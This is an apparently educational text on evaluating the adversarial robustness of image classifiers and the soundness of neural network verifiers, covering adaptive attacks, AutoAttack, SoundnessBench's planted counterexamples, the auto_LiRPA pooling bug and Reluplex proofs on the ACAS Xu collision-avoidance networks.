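Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A change from 0.66 to 0.67 leaves the code the same. The developers combined the encoding with adversarial training, which trains a network on counterexamples that an attack finds during training, and reported 80% accuracy under attack. A later attack cut this to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding kept about 50%, so adding the encoding had made the network less robust, probably because the developers had trained it against too weak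 an attack.

Gradients can also be random. If a defence changes the image at random each time, a gradient calculated for one random choice may be a poor guide for the next. An attacker can fix this by averaging the gradients over several choices. One defence randomly switched off parts of the network, and averaging ten gradients per step was enough to cut its accuracy to 0%.

Finally, gradients can vanish. PixelDefend processes the image in a long series of steps, and the gradient through them is a product with one factor per step. If each of a hundred steps halved the gradient, about 10⁻³⁰ of it would remain. The attack on PixelDefend used an approximate gradient that avoided this product.

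A paper's own results often show signs of obfuscation. An attacker who can use the gradient should do at least as well as one who cannot, and attacks should succeed more often as ε grows. "Thermometer Encoding: One Hot Way to Resist Adversarial Examples" reported 80% accuracy under direct attack but only 67% on counterexamples made for a different network, so the direct attack was missing counterexamples.

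A checklist of such signs helps, but it cannot prove that a defence is robust. Carlini and colleagues, who published one in 2019, warned that some completely ineffective defences probably satisfy every item on it.

### Adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs for a particular defence after studying how it works. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that almost no defence papers included one in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. They examined thirteen recent defences from leading conferences, most of them published with an adaptive evaluation, and got past all thirteen. The developers of twelve confirmed the results, and those of the thirteenth did not reply.

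Some of the failures were surprisingly simple. One defence trained several networks to disagree with each other in useful ways, so that a single change to the image would be less likely to fool them all. Its developers reported about 48% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.01, using PGD and similar attacks with only ten steps. Tramèr and colleagues improved the attack bit by bit:

| Attack | Accuracy left |
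|---|---|
| Original evaluation | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| A different attack on the images that remained | 5% |
| More attempts with that attack | 0% |

The network was the same throughout. Running PGD for more than 250 steps brought no further improvement, but that reflected the limits of this version of the attack and did not establish 10% as the true figure.

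A second defence, k-winners-take-all, was designed to make gradients useless to attackers. In each layer it keeps only the k largest values and sets the others to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which values survive, so the network's scores jump. Its developers reported 50.0% accuracy under attack for a version with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging gradients over 20,000 random points near the current image, and their attack reduced the accuracy to 0.16%.

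In a third case, a figure in the original paper was enough to show that the attack had failed. The defence, which combined several networks using error-correcting codes, kept nearly 40% accuracy at ε = 0.5. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change that large can turn every image into the same uniform grey. The network gives that grey image only one label, so with ten equally common classes, its robust accuracy can't exceed 10%. The developers had offered the same results as evidence that the defence did not hide gradients. The attack had failed because of a numerically unstable calculation. After Tramèr and colleagues removed it and strengthened the attack, accuracy at the much smaller ε of 0.031 fell from 57% to under 5%.

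Tramèr and colleagues conclude that, for any given attack, someone can build a defence that stops the attack without being robust. They call this an informal "no-free-lunch-theorem". Network B in the worked example shows why it is plausible. If an attack tests the bump, we can build another network with the bump somewhere else. Resisting earlier attacks, including adaptive ones, is therefore only a sanity check on a new defence.

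Published defences have since failed in the same way outside image classification. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks got past defences against the manipulation of language models.

### AutoAttack and the present standard

Adaptive attacks take skill and time, and developers have little incentive to break their own defences. Croce and Hein therefore built AutoAttack to run without tuning. It combines four attacks, and a defence fails on an image if any of them succeeds.

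Two of the four are improved versions of PGD. They start with large steps and, when progress stalls, halve the step size and return to the best point found so far. One of them also replaces the usual loss with, in effect, the margin divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. For scores of 6, 4 and 1 this gives 2/5, and multiplying all the scores by 1,000 doesn't change the result, so a developer cannot flatten this measure by scaling up the scores. The third attack looks for the smallest change that alters the answer. The fourth, Square Attack, searches at random and uses no gradients.

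Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks that do not use randomness. For 48 of them, accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original paper reported, and for 13 the difference was more than 10 percentage points. The developers of the remaining network had used 180 restarts in their own attack, and AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of their result.

The four attacks gave very different results on a k-winners-take-all network with a reported accuracy of 52.4% under attack. The smallest-change attack broke no images, leaving accuracy at 79.28%, while Square Attack reduced it to 20.44%. Together, the four attacks reduced it to 18.50%, well below the published figure, but Tramèr and colleagues reduced it to 0.16% with an attack designed for this defence.

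AutoAttack is now the usual test. *RobustBench* (2020) introduced a public leaderboard based on it, and *VanillaBench* (2026) describes that leaderboard as the most widely used standard benchmark for robustness. RobustBench asks for networks without randomness or internal optimisation loops, because these often just make gradient attacks harder. It makes an exception for defences with provable guarantees. It also accepts results from adaptive attacks, partly to discourage developers from fitting their defences to AutoAttack.

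Measured accuracy still depends heavily on the choice of attack. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), networks trained on CIFAR-10 with one method are 51.31% accurate under 50-step PGD and 42.43% accurate under AutoAttack. Shortcuts in evaluation are also common. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out one of AutoAttack's four attacks, on the grounds that it is much less effective, and uses a quarter of the test images. Its figures are about 0.5% higher than the leaderboard's.

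*Auto-ART* (2026) reviews recent work on evaluating robustness and describes the question of how to do so reliably as "contested and evolving". It cites evidence that even TRADES, a well-established variant of adversarial training, can hide gradients under some training settings. It also cites work showing that evaluators overstated the robustness of defences that clean images with diffusion models, partly by miscalculating gradients.

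Tramèr and colleagues argued that no automatic tool could ever evaluate defences comprehensively. That prediction may prove wrong, since language models can now do much of a skilled programmer's work. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) measures whether these models can break published image defences on their own.

### How close attacks come to the truth

A network's accuracy under a strong attack can still be very close to its true robust accuracy, and in a few cases we can check. Croce and Hein tested an MNIST network whose developers had trained it to be easy to verify and had proved that its robust accuracy was at least 93.32%. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%, at most 0.64 points above the true figure. The original paper had reported 96.38% under a weaker attack.

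Adversarial training has also held up well. Athalye and colleagues measured 47% accuracy under attack for the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues and could not refute its claims. Two years later, AutoAttack lowered the figure to 44.04%. Since much better attacks reduced accuracy by only three points, rather than to zero, it is reasonable to trust such a network more than an untested one. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still counts adversarial training among the few defences that withstand adaptive attacks, but says that the method scales poorly and reduces accuracy on ordinary images.

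*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) argues that hidden gradients are unlikely to inflate an AutoAttack result, because one of AutoAttack's four attacks, Square Attack, does not need gradients. This is a good argument about hidden gradients, but a random search like Square Attack can also miss rare counterexamples. The k-winners-take-all results suggest that the four attacks together can fail on a sizeable minority of images that an attack made for the defence would break.

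The networks on which we can check an attack against a proof are not typical, because their developers usually trained them to be easy to verify. An attack that does well on them may do worse on a network whose design makes adversarial examples hard to find.

### Testing the attack with a planted weakness

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, proposed a way to test the attack. They change the defended network so that a counterexample certainly exists, then check whether the developers' own attack finds one.

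For each test image, they sample many slightly altered copies from inside the perturbation region and at least one from its edge. They replace the network's last layer with a new one trained to separate the inner copies from the edge copies, and leave the other layers unchanged. If the new layer separates them perfectly, each edge copy is a counterexample for the original image. They also try random sampling with a similar number of attempts, because passing the test is weak evidence of an attack's strength if random guessing can pass it too.

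An attack passes if it succeeds on at least 95% of the images. Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of thirteen published defences, and eleven of the evaluations failed. For one defence that nobody had yet broken, the original attack found the planted counterexample only 4% of the time, because a programming error let some layers keep updating their internal statistics during the attack, which changed the network's behaviour. With the error fixed and 75 steps instead of 20, the attack found the planted counterexample every time and reduced the accuracy of the real defence from 60.15% to at most 1%.

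Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, the developers had set a working attack to move away from the network's own answer instead of the correct one, so it sometimes corrected the network's mistakes. The test missed this error because the modified network classifies every original image correctly. In the other, the planted counterexamples were too easy to find, and random sampling found more than 75% of them. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore treat passing as necessary but not sufficient for a credible evaluation. SoundnessBench, a later benchmark, plants counterexamples to test verifiers.

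### What a failed attack supports

Suppose an attack finds nothing at a particular image. How likely is it that the network is robust there? Let p be the probability of robustness before the attack, and m the probability that the attack would miss if a counterexample existed. By Bayes' rule, the probability afterwards is

p / ( p + (1 − p)·m )

If p is 50% and m is 5%, the answer is about 95%. If p is 10% and m is still 5%, it is only 69%. If p is 50% and m is 96%, as for the faulty attack that found 4% of the planted counterexamples, the answer is 51%, so we learn almost nothing from the attack.

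We cannot get either number from the attack's result. A planted-weakness test gives an estimate of m, but only for the modified network. To use it for the original, we would have to assume that real counterexamples are about as easy to find as planted ones. Past experience with other defences does not give a reliable value either, since a new defence may work differently. Developers also tend to revise a defence until the attack stops succeeding, which favours designs whose counterexamples the attack often misses.

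Tramèr and colleagues reduced one defence's accuracy from 55% to 37%. They thought it unlikely that a better attack would achieve much more, because the defence was simple and extra steps and restarts had gained only about one percentage point. They still wrote that, without a certificate, "our evaluation will ultimately always be empirical".

Random restarts do support a weaker conclusion that needs no assumptions about the network. If twenty independent random starts all fail, we can say with 95% confidence that at most 14% of starting points lead the attack to a counterexample, because with any larger share, twenty failures would occur less than 5% of the time. A million failures would lower this limit to about 3 in a million. But a million starts would almost certainly all fail on the ten-input version of network B too, because only about 3 in 10¹⁷ of its starting points lead to a counterexample.

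## Counterexamples planted where attacks do not find them

The ten-input version of network B defeats PGD, but nobody would train a network like it. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, showed that training can produce networks with the same weakness. They trained 26 networks to misclassify inputs chosen in advance and to resist attack everywhere else, then attacked the networks. The attacks found no counterexample in 206 perturbation regions, although each region contains a planted one.

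We know from the start that these networks contain counterexamples, so we can tell when an attack has missed one, whereas with most networks we learn this only when a better attack succeeds.

Zhou and colleagues built these networks to test verifiers, which are programs and can have bugs. The usual check is to run several verifiers on the same problem and compare their answers, but this exposes a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. In the 2023 verification competition, the verifier Marabou reported that it had proved every property in a set about vision transformers, which are image classifiers built like language models. No other tool found a counterexample to any of these properties. The proofs later turned out to be invalid because of a problem with an external solver.

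The same set produced a similar result in 2026. According to Ladner and colleagues, the verifier ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties, while the next-best tool proved 123 and no tool found a counterexample. ACT may be right about all 200, but comparing its results with those of other tools cannot confirm this. ACT did not enter the part of the competition that contained planted counterexamples.

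### Training a network to hide a mistake

The networks in SoundnessBench sort lists of 10, 25 or 75 random numbers between −1 and 1 into two classes. The labels are also random, and ε is 0.2 or 0.5. For each network, Zhou and colleagues generated 20 lists whose perturbation regions do not overlap. They planted a counterexample in each of ten regions and planted none in the other ten, so that a verifier's developers could not assume that every property in the benchmark is false.

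To choose a counterexample, they moved every number in the list up or down by between 98% and 100% of ε. The planted input, x*, therefore lies close to a corner of the region. They then trained the network to minimise the sum of two losses. The planting loss is the average, over all planted inputs, of

max(0, h(x*) + 0.01)

where h is the margin. If the margin at x* is 0.5, the loss there is 0.51. It reaches zero when the margin falls to −0.01, and from then on the training stops pushing the margin down. The usual classification loss would keep pushing, and Zhou and colleagues found that this made the counterexamples more obvious to attacks.

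The robustness loss comes from adversarial training, with PGD attacking each of the 20 regions in every pass through the data. Ordinary adversarial training, which uses each input PGD finds once and then discards it, did not work here. The planting loss keeps pulling the margin below zero at x*, and correcting the network at the latest attack point often made it fail again at earlier ones. Zhou and colleagues kept the 300 most recent attack points for each list in a sliding window and trained on all of them at once.

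Both techniques turned out to be necessary. Zhou and colleagues compared different settings on four versions of a small convolutional network, training each version five times. The table gives the average number of counterexamples, out of ten planted, that stayed hidden from attacks:

| Planting loss | Attack points kept per list | Counterexamples still hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Usual classification loss | 300 | 0.7 |
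| Small margin | 1 | 0 |
| Small margin | 10 | 0 |
| Small margin | 100 | 5.6 |
| Small margin | 300 | 7.4 |

### How well the counterexamples are hidden

All 260 planted inputs were real counterexamples. Zhou and colleagues attacked every region with PGD, using 1,000 random restarts of 5,000 steps each, and with AutoAttack. They discarded the 54 regions where an attack succeeded or the network misclassified the original list, and kept the other 206.

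On those 206 regions, attacked accuracy is 100% and true robust accuracy is 0%. The gap is this large partly because Zhou and colleagues kept only the regions where the attacks failed. Across all 260 regions, the attacks still missed about 79% of the counterexamples. By Bayes' rule, at that miss rate, a failed attack raises the probability that a network is robust from 50% to only 56%.

For two of the networks, Zhou and colleagues measured the distance from each planted input to the nearest input that the network classifies correctly. They searched for the nearest input with PGD, so the distances are approximate. The average was 0.00026 for a convolutional network that takes 25 numbers as input and 0.00073 for a vision transformer that takes 75. Changing each number by less than 0.001 is therefore typically enough to make the network classify the input correctly.

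A pocket this small is hard to find. The convolutional network's region is 1 unit wide in every direction. If the misclassified pocket extended only 0.00026 from the planted input in each direction, it would fill about one part in 10⁸² of the region. The measurement gives only the distance to the pocket's nearest edge, so the real pocket may be much longer in some directions. Still, if PGD takes steps of 0.01, each step moves every number almost 40 times that distance and can easily jump over the pocket. The gradient probably helps little, because the dip in the margin is shallow and training has raised the margin at the places where PGD usually ends up.

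An attacker who knew how Zhou and colleagues chose the planted counterexamples could do better by searching only near the corners of the region. A region with ten input dimensions has 1,024 corners, which is manageable, but one with 75 dimensions has about 4 × 10²². The counterexamples are hidden from standard attacks, though an adaptive attack might well find some of them. Zhou and colleagues expect attacks to improve and suggest retraining the networks against any new attack that exposes the counterexamples.

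We can't tell from these networks how often attacks miss counterexamples in practice. The data are synthetic, the networks are small, and Zhou and colleagues planted the weaknesses using a loss that ordinary training doesn't include. But the benchmark proves that millions of PGD steps and AutoAttack can both fail on a trained network that is not robust. The recipe is also fairly reliable. Across training runs with different random seeds, attacks missed between 4 and 10 of the ten counterexamples in one network and between 8 and 10 in another.

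### What the verifiers reported

Zhou and colleagues ran seven versions of four verifiers on the 206 false properties, with a limit of 100 seconds for each. Because the properties are false, any proof a verifier reported would be wrong.

The verifiers found few of the counterexamples. Many verifiers begin with a quick attack, which the networks' training had made largely ineffective, and the slower search that follows usually gave no answer within the time limit. No version of any verifier found any of the 72 counterexamples in the vision transformers, the tanh networks and the networks with two convolutional layers. PyRAT found none in any network. The highest success rate was 65%, achieved by a version of α,β-CROWN, the verifier that later won the 2026 competition. That rate is the average for two sigmoid networks and represents only four of eleven counterexamples, because α,β-CROWN found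 the single one hidden in the first network and three of the ten hidden in the second.

Some versions reported proofs of false properties:

| Verifier | False proofs | Networks affected |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on activations | 10 | average pooling |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting inputs | 7 | average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on activations | 10 | average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting inputs | 4 | average pooling |
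| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 | tanh, vision transformers |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | none |
| PyRAT | 0 | none |

PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou cannot handle vision transformers, so they were tested on 186 properties instead of 206. No verifier reported a false proof on the fully connected networks, the sigmoid networks or the convolutional ReLU networks without pooling.

False proofs can easily look like good performance. On the vision transformers, the 2023 version of Marabou also reported proving every property that had no planted counterexample, while α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT proved none of them. In an ordinary comparison, Marabou would have looked like the best tool by far.

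### The average-pooling bug

Zhou and colleagues traced the false proofs from α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT to auto_LiRPA, a library that both verifiers use to calculate bounds. The library mishandled average pooling, a type of layer that replaces each small patch of an image with the average of its values. The width of a patch is the kernel size, and the distance from one patch to the next is the stride. Patches lie side by side if the two are equal and overlap if the stride is smaller. auto_LiRPA treated the two as equal even when they were not, and gave no warning.

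A simplified example shows how such an assumption can produce a false proof. A row has four values, each between 0 and 0.6, and is covered by patches of three values with a stride of one. The two patches share the middle two values. The margin is 1 minus the sum of the two patch averages. If all four values are 0.6, both averages are 0.6 and the margin is −0.2, so the network is not robust. But a program that counted each value in only one patch would calculate that the sum is at most 4 × 0.6/3 = 0.8 and report a proof that the margin is at least 0.2.

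Branch and bound does not protect against this kind of error, because the same faulty calculation bounds every sub-problem. Comparing α,β-CROWN with NeuralSAT would not have helped either, and their agreement would have made the wrong answer look more credible. Different groups develop the two verifiers, but both reported the same false proofs on some of the average-pooling networks because they share the library.

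Zhou and colleagues gave their test cases to the developers of auto_LiRPA, who fixed the bug. Both verifiers now use the corrected version. Three members of the SoundnessBench team had helped create auto_LiRPA, so they were partly testing their own software. The cause of Marabou's false proofs is still unknown, but Marabou's developers suspect a problem in how it works with Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program.

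### How serious a bug has to be

A benchmark that exposes some bugs may miss others. To test how sensitive their benchmark is, Zhou and colleagues added bugs to the verifiers α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, ran them on four small convolutional networks, and made the bugs gradually worse until the verifiers reported false proofs.

One of these bugs made the verifier discard a random share of the new sub-problems after each split. This is a serious violation of soundness, since a counterexample may lie in a part that the verifier never examines. Yet the first false proof appeared only when the share reached 38% to 45%, depending on the network and the verifier, so a verifier that discarded a third of its new sub-problems would have passed the test.

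The likely reason is that the search still ran out of time. If a verifier splits each sub-problem in two and throws away a third of the new sub-problems, each split leaves 1.33 on average. The list of open sub-problems therefore keeps growing, and the run ends in a timeout instead of a false proof. The list tends to empty only when the share thrown away approaches one half.

The other bug made the perturbation region and the calculated ranges inside the network too narrow. Zhou and colleagues had to shrink them by 26% to 50% before the first false proof appeared. Testing a verifier this way has the same limitation as attacking a network, because a clean result doesn't show that the verifier has no bugs.

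Larger networks would not necessarily make the test more sensitive. Zhou and colleagues used small networks because verifiers often time out on large ones, and a timeout provides no evidence about whether a verifier is sound. Even on these small networks, α,β-CROWN with activation splitting proved only 45% of the properties that had no planted counterexamples when the networks had one convolutional layer, and 17.5% when they had three.

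### The 2026 competition

The α,β-CROWN team built a new version of SoundnessBench for the 2026 competition. It has 60 properties and two networks made from standard components such as convolutions and ReLUs. Some of the properties have planted counterexamples that PGD and similar methods should find difficult to discover. Ladner and colleagues report these results:

| Tool | Properties proved | Counterexamples found | Penalties |
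|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 |
| n2v | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 11 | 0 | 0 |

SuperSimple is a deliberately basic baseline tool. It searches for counterexamples using only PGD, then tries to prove the property with an incomplete verifier. Its PGD search found no counterexamples. SuperSimple gave no answer on 49 properties, most of which were false even though the attack had failed on them.

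Neither the Vibecheck team nor the α,β-CROWN team has stated which part of its tool found the counterexamples, so exhaustive search may not deserve the credit. Vibecheck's developers describe a branch-and-bound search and mention no attack, but the version of α,β-CROWN that Zhou and colleagues tested also ran PGD. The other tools' results do not show which method was responsible. n2v's developers list PGD among its methods, and it found 14 counterexamples without proving a single property, so a better PGD search might have succeeded where SuperSimple's failed. CORA, which splits both inputs and ReLUs, found no counterexamples. The α,β-CROWN team may also have had an advantage, since it designed the problems.

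The organisers penalise both wrong answers and reports of a violation without a valid counterexample, so NeuralSAT's eight penalties and α,β-CROWN's one were not necessarily for false proofs.

### Other problems with known answers

In SoundnessBench, nobody knows in advance whether the properties without planted counterexamples are true. If a verifier fails to prove one of them, the verifier may be too weak or the property may be false. The SAT ReLU benchmark, which Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester proposed for the competition, avoids this problem by starting from logic puzzles with known solutions.

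Each puzzle is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and a solution is a choice of true or false for each variable that satisfies every clause. Manino generated 50 puzzles with a solution and 50 without, and turned each into a ReLU network with one input per variable, where 1 means true and 0 means false. A single ReLU can check a clause. For the example above, ReLU(c − a − b) is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. Inputs between 0 and 1 could produce spurious solutions, so the network has an extra output that rules them out. A counterexample then exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

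The counterexamples in SAT ReLU are easier to find than those planted in SoundnessBench. n2v and its predecessor NNV found all 50, even though they could not prove any of the 50 true properties. SAT ReLU therefore tests whether a verifier can recognise true properties, but it is a weaker test of what happens when the initial attack fails. NeuralSAT answered all 100 SAT ReLU problems correctly, despite receiving eight penalties on SoundnessBench.

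In *Testing neural network verifiers with known-answer problems*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) constructed problems whose answers they could derive mathematically, without training a network to have a hidden counterexample. They found a bug in widely used verifiers and several problems in how the verifiers handle numerical tolerances.

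## Aircraft collision networks: the first exhaustive proofs and the worst case

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. When another aircraft, the intruder, comes near, the system advises whether to turn and in which direction. Its developers first stored the advice in a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, which is a lot of memory for certified aircraft electronics, so they explored neural networks as a replacement. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tested a new complete verifier on an early prototype of these networks. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, while earlier dedicated tools had handled only very small networks, for example ones with 10 to 20 hidden units.

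The prototype consists of 45 networks, which together take up less than three megabytes. Each has five inputs: the distance to the intruder (ρ), the direction to the intruder (θ), the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own (ψ), and the speeds of the two aircraft. The system chooses a network based on the previous advisory (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation (nine values). That network scores five advisories: "clear of conflict", a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees per second), and a strong left or right turn (3 degrees per second). The system picks the advisory with the lowest score.

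Engineers had tested the collision-avoidance system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient for the networks, because faulty advice could still occur at inputs between the simulated ones.

### A safety property as inequalities

Katz and colleagues wrote down ten properties that the networks should have. Property 3 requires that a network never answers "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft. In feet, radians and feet per second, this situation is the set of inputs with

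1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800,  −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06,  ψ ≥ 3.10,  v_own ≥ 980,  v_int ≥ 960

A heading of π, or about 3.14, means that the aircraft are flying in exactly opposite directions. At these speeds they cover the distance between them in less than a second. We can define a margin as before, except that the lowest score now wins:

h(x) = (score of "clear of conflict") − (lowest score of any other advisory)

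The property, which involves no adversary, holds if h(x) > 0 for every x in the region. The region contains every encounter of this kind, not just a small neighbourhood of one input, so a proof covers more of the network's behaviour in use than a proof about one photograph does. The proof still covers only the network's scores. Showing that an aircraft that follows the advice avoids a collision would require a further analysis of how the aircraft move.

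### How Reluplex searches

A network without ReLUs is a set of linear equations, so the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programming, can decide whether any input violates a property like this one. It gives every variable a value and allows some values to be outside their permitted ranges while it works. It then moves these variables back into range one at a time, adjusting others so that the equations still hold. If a variable is out of range and no other variable can move in a direction that would help, the constraints have no solution.

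Reluplex extends this idea to ReLUs. It treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables and temporarily allows the output to differ from max(0, input). It corrects each mismatch by changing one of the two variables.

Katz and colleagues demonstrate this on a tiny network with output y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). They ask whether some x between 0 and 1 puts y between 0.5 and 1, inclusive. All variables start at 0.

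1. The output y is too low, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5.
2. Since y is the sum of the two ReLU outputs, it raises the first of these to 0.5.
3. The first ReLU now has an input of 0 and an output of 0.5, so Reluplex raises its input to 0.5.
4. That input equals x, so x becomes 0.5.
5. The input of the second ReLU is −x, so it becomes −0.5. Its output is already 0, as it should be.

Everything now agrees, and x = 0.5 is a solution. Reluplex found it without deciding in advance which ReLUs were on.

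Repairs can also loop forever, since fixing one ReLU may break another. Reluplex therefore counts the repairs to each ReLU and splits on it after the fifth. This guarantees that the search ends, for much the same reason as in the small worked example.

Reluplex also keeps narrowing the range of each variable. If the input of a ReLU can no longer be negative, that ReLU must be on and needs no split. Katz and colleagues often had to split only about 10% of the ReLUs before the narrowed ranges determined the rest. When the ranges contradict each other, Reluplex abandons the case, sometimes undoing several splits at once. For example, if the first five of eight nested splits already led to the contradiction, it can undo the last three immediately.

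### What the first proofs cost

The original results were:

| Property | Proved | Violated | Timeouts | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: the "clear of conflict" score stays below a threshold | 41 | 0 | 4 | 110 |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 1 | 35 | 0 | 23 |
| 3. Intruder ahead and approaching: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
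| 4. Intruder ahead, moving away more slowly: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 5. Near intruder from the left: "strong right" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 0 | 0 | 1 | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 11 |
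| 9. Near intruder after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 28 |
| 10. Far-away intruder: "clear of conflict" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

Reluplex settled 166 of the 171 questions in about ten days of computing. A proof of property 1 took an average of 2.7 hours and about 37,000 splits. That is slow, but 300 ReLUs have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ activation patterns, so the search avoided checking almost all of them individually.

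General-purpose solvers did much worse than Reluplex. On eight simpler questions with a limit of four hours each, CVC4 and Z3 solved none, two others solved two each, and the commercial optimiser Gurobi solved three. Gurobi took about a second on the questions it could solve without splitting and timed out on the rest. Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds.

Only some of the violations were faults in the network. Property 2 was too strict. Katz and colleagues report that its 35 violations were later judged acceptable because the networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advice, even when the intruder is far away. The counterexample to property 8 did expose a fault, an input at which the network's output differed from the lookup table's. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

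Katz and colleagues also tested ordinary robustness around five inputs. At one of them, Reluplex found a counterexample for ε = 0.05 in 24 seconds and took ten minutes to prove that none exists for ε = 0.025. At another, proving robustness took 6 seconds for ε = 0.01 and four hours for ε = 0.1, because a larger region leaves more ReLUs undecided.

To save time, Reluplex used ordinary floating-point arithmetic for these first proofs. It checked the accumulated rounding error every 5,000 pivot steps and recalculated its equations if the error was too large, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee soundness.

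### Splitting inputs or splitting neurons

Reluplex splits on ReLUs, but with only five inputs, splitting the input ranges is also practical. Halving every range gives 32 boxes, and cutting each range into eight gives 32,768, which a computer can process quickly.

Each cut also tightens the bounds considerably. A ReLU in the first layer receives a weighted sum of the inputs. If five inputs contribute equally to the width of that sum's range, halving the range of one input makes the sum's range 10% narrower. With 3,072 pixel values contributing equally, it becomes only 0.016% narrower, so the bounds barely improve. Splitting a ReLU instead removes the need to relax it, however many pixels feed into it.

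Bunel and colleagues introduced their ReLU-splitting strategy for convolutional networks with many inputs, on which earlier methods often failed. For this reason, *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) considers only ReLU splitting. Some current tools, such as PyRAT, use both input splitting and ReLU splitting. PyRAT's developers describe splitting inputs on smaller problems and ReLUs on larger ReLU networks.

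Having few inputs also limits how many activation patterns can occur. Each ReLU in the first layer of an ACAS Xu network switches along a flat surface in the five-dimensional input space. Fifty such surfaces, one for each ReLU in the layer, divide the space into at most

C(50,0) + C(50,1) + … + C(50,5) = 2,369,936

pieces, where C(50,k) is the number of ways to choose k of the 50. Without this geometric limit there could be 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. Within each piece, the next layer can again make at most 2,369,936 pieces, and so on. Six layers therefore allow at most about 2 × 10³⁸ patterns instead of 2 × 10⁹⁰. With 50 or more inputs, all 2⁵⁰ patterns of the first layer may occur.

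### From hours to seconds

The ACAS Xu networks are still a standard test for verifiers. The 2026 competition tested properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and the other six properties on one network each, for a total of 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds each. According to Ladner and colleagues, the tools α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck settled all of them. They proved that the property holds in 139 problems and found counterexamples in the other 47. The 186 problems include the five on which Reluplex had timed out.

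From their order, the first 45 problems in the competition's list appear to be property 1 on each network. PyRAT proved each in 1.1 to 2.8 seconds, excluding startup time, whereas Reluplex had needed hours. Part of the speedup comes from hardware, since all three tools ran on machines with graphics processors.

### Why a counterexample is easy to check

Progress on ACAS Xu does not mean that verification is always fast. A yes-or-no question is in the class NP if every "yes" answer has short evidence that a computer can check quickly. "Does this network have a counterexample in this region?" is in NP because the counterexample is the evidence, and a computer can check it by running the network once.

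Katz and colleagues gave this argument in 2017, but Sälzer and Lange (2022) point out a gap in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*. The evidence has to be short, and Katz and colleagues had not shown that a counterexample can be written with a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead use the activation pattern as evidence, which takes one bit per ReLU. Once the pattern is fixed, finding a counterexample is a linear program, which a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. By a standard theorem, if a linear program with rational coefficients has an optimal solution, it has one of limited length. A network with a counterexample therefore has a short one.

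Checking evidence is much easier than finding it. The counterexample to property 8 consists of five numbers, but Reluplex took 11 hours and 116,697 splits to find it.

### A logic puzzle as a network

Verification is also at least as hard as any other problem in NP. To show this, it is enough to turn 3-SAT, which is already known to be this hard, into a verification problem. 3-SAT asks whether a logic puzzle like those in the SAT ReLU benchmark, with three terms in each clause, has a solution. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) has an example with four variables:

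(a or b or c) and (not a or b or not c) and (not b or c or d)

As in that benchmark, 1 stands for true and 0 for false, and each clause gets a ReLU that equals 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true:

v₁ = ReLU(1 − a − b − c)
v₂ = ReLU(a + c − b − 1)
v₃ = ReLU(b − c − d)

To reject inputs between 0 and 1, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, use the function t(x) = x − ReLU(2x − 1), which is 0 at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive in between. We can add everything up and call the result the margin:

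h = v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + t(a) + t(b) + t(c) + t(d)

Let the original input be 0.5 for all four variables, and let ε be 0.5, so each variable can range from 0 to 1. The margin at the original input is 2. At a = 0, b = 1, c = 1, d = 0, every term is zero, so this input is both a counterexample and a solution to the puzzle. If all four variables are 0, the first clause fails and the margin is 1.

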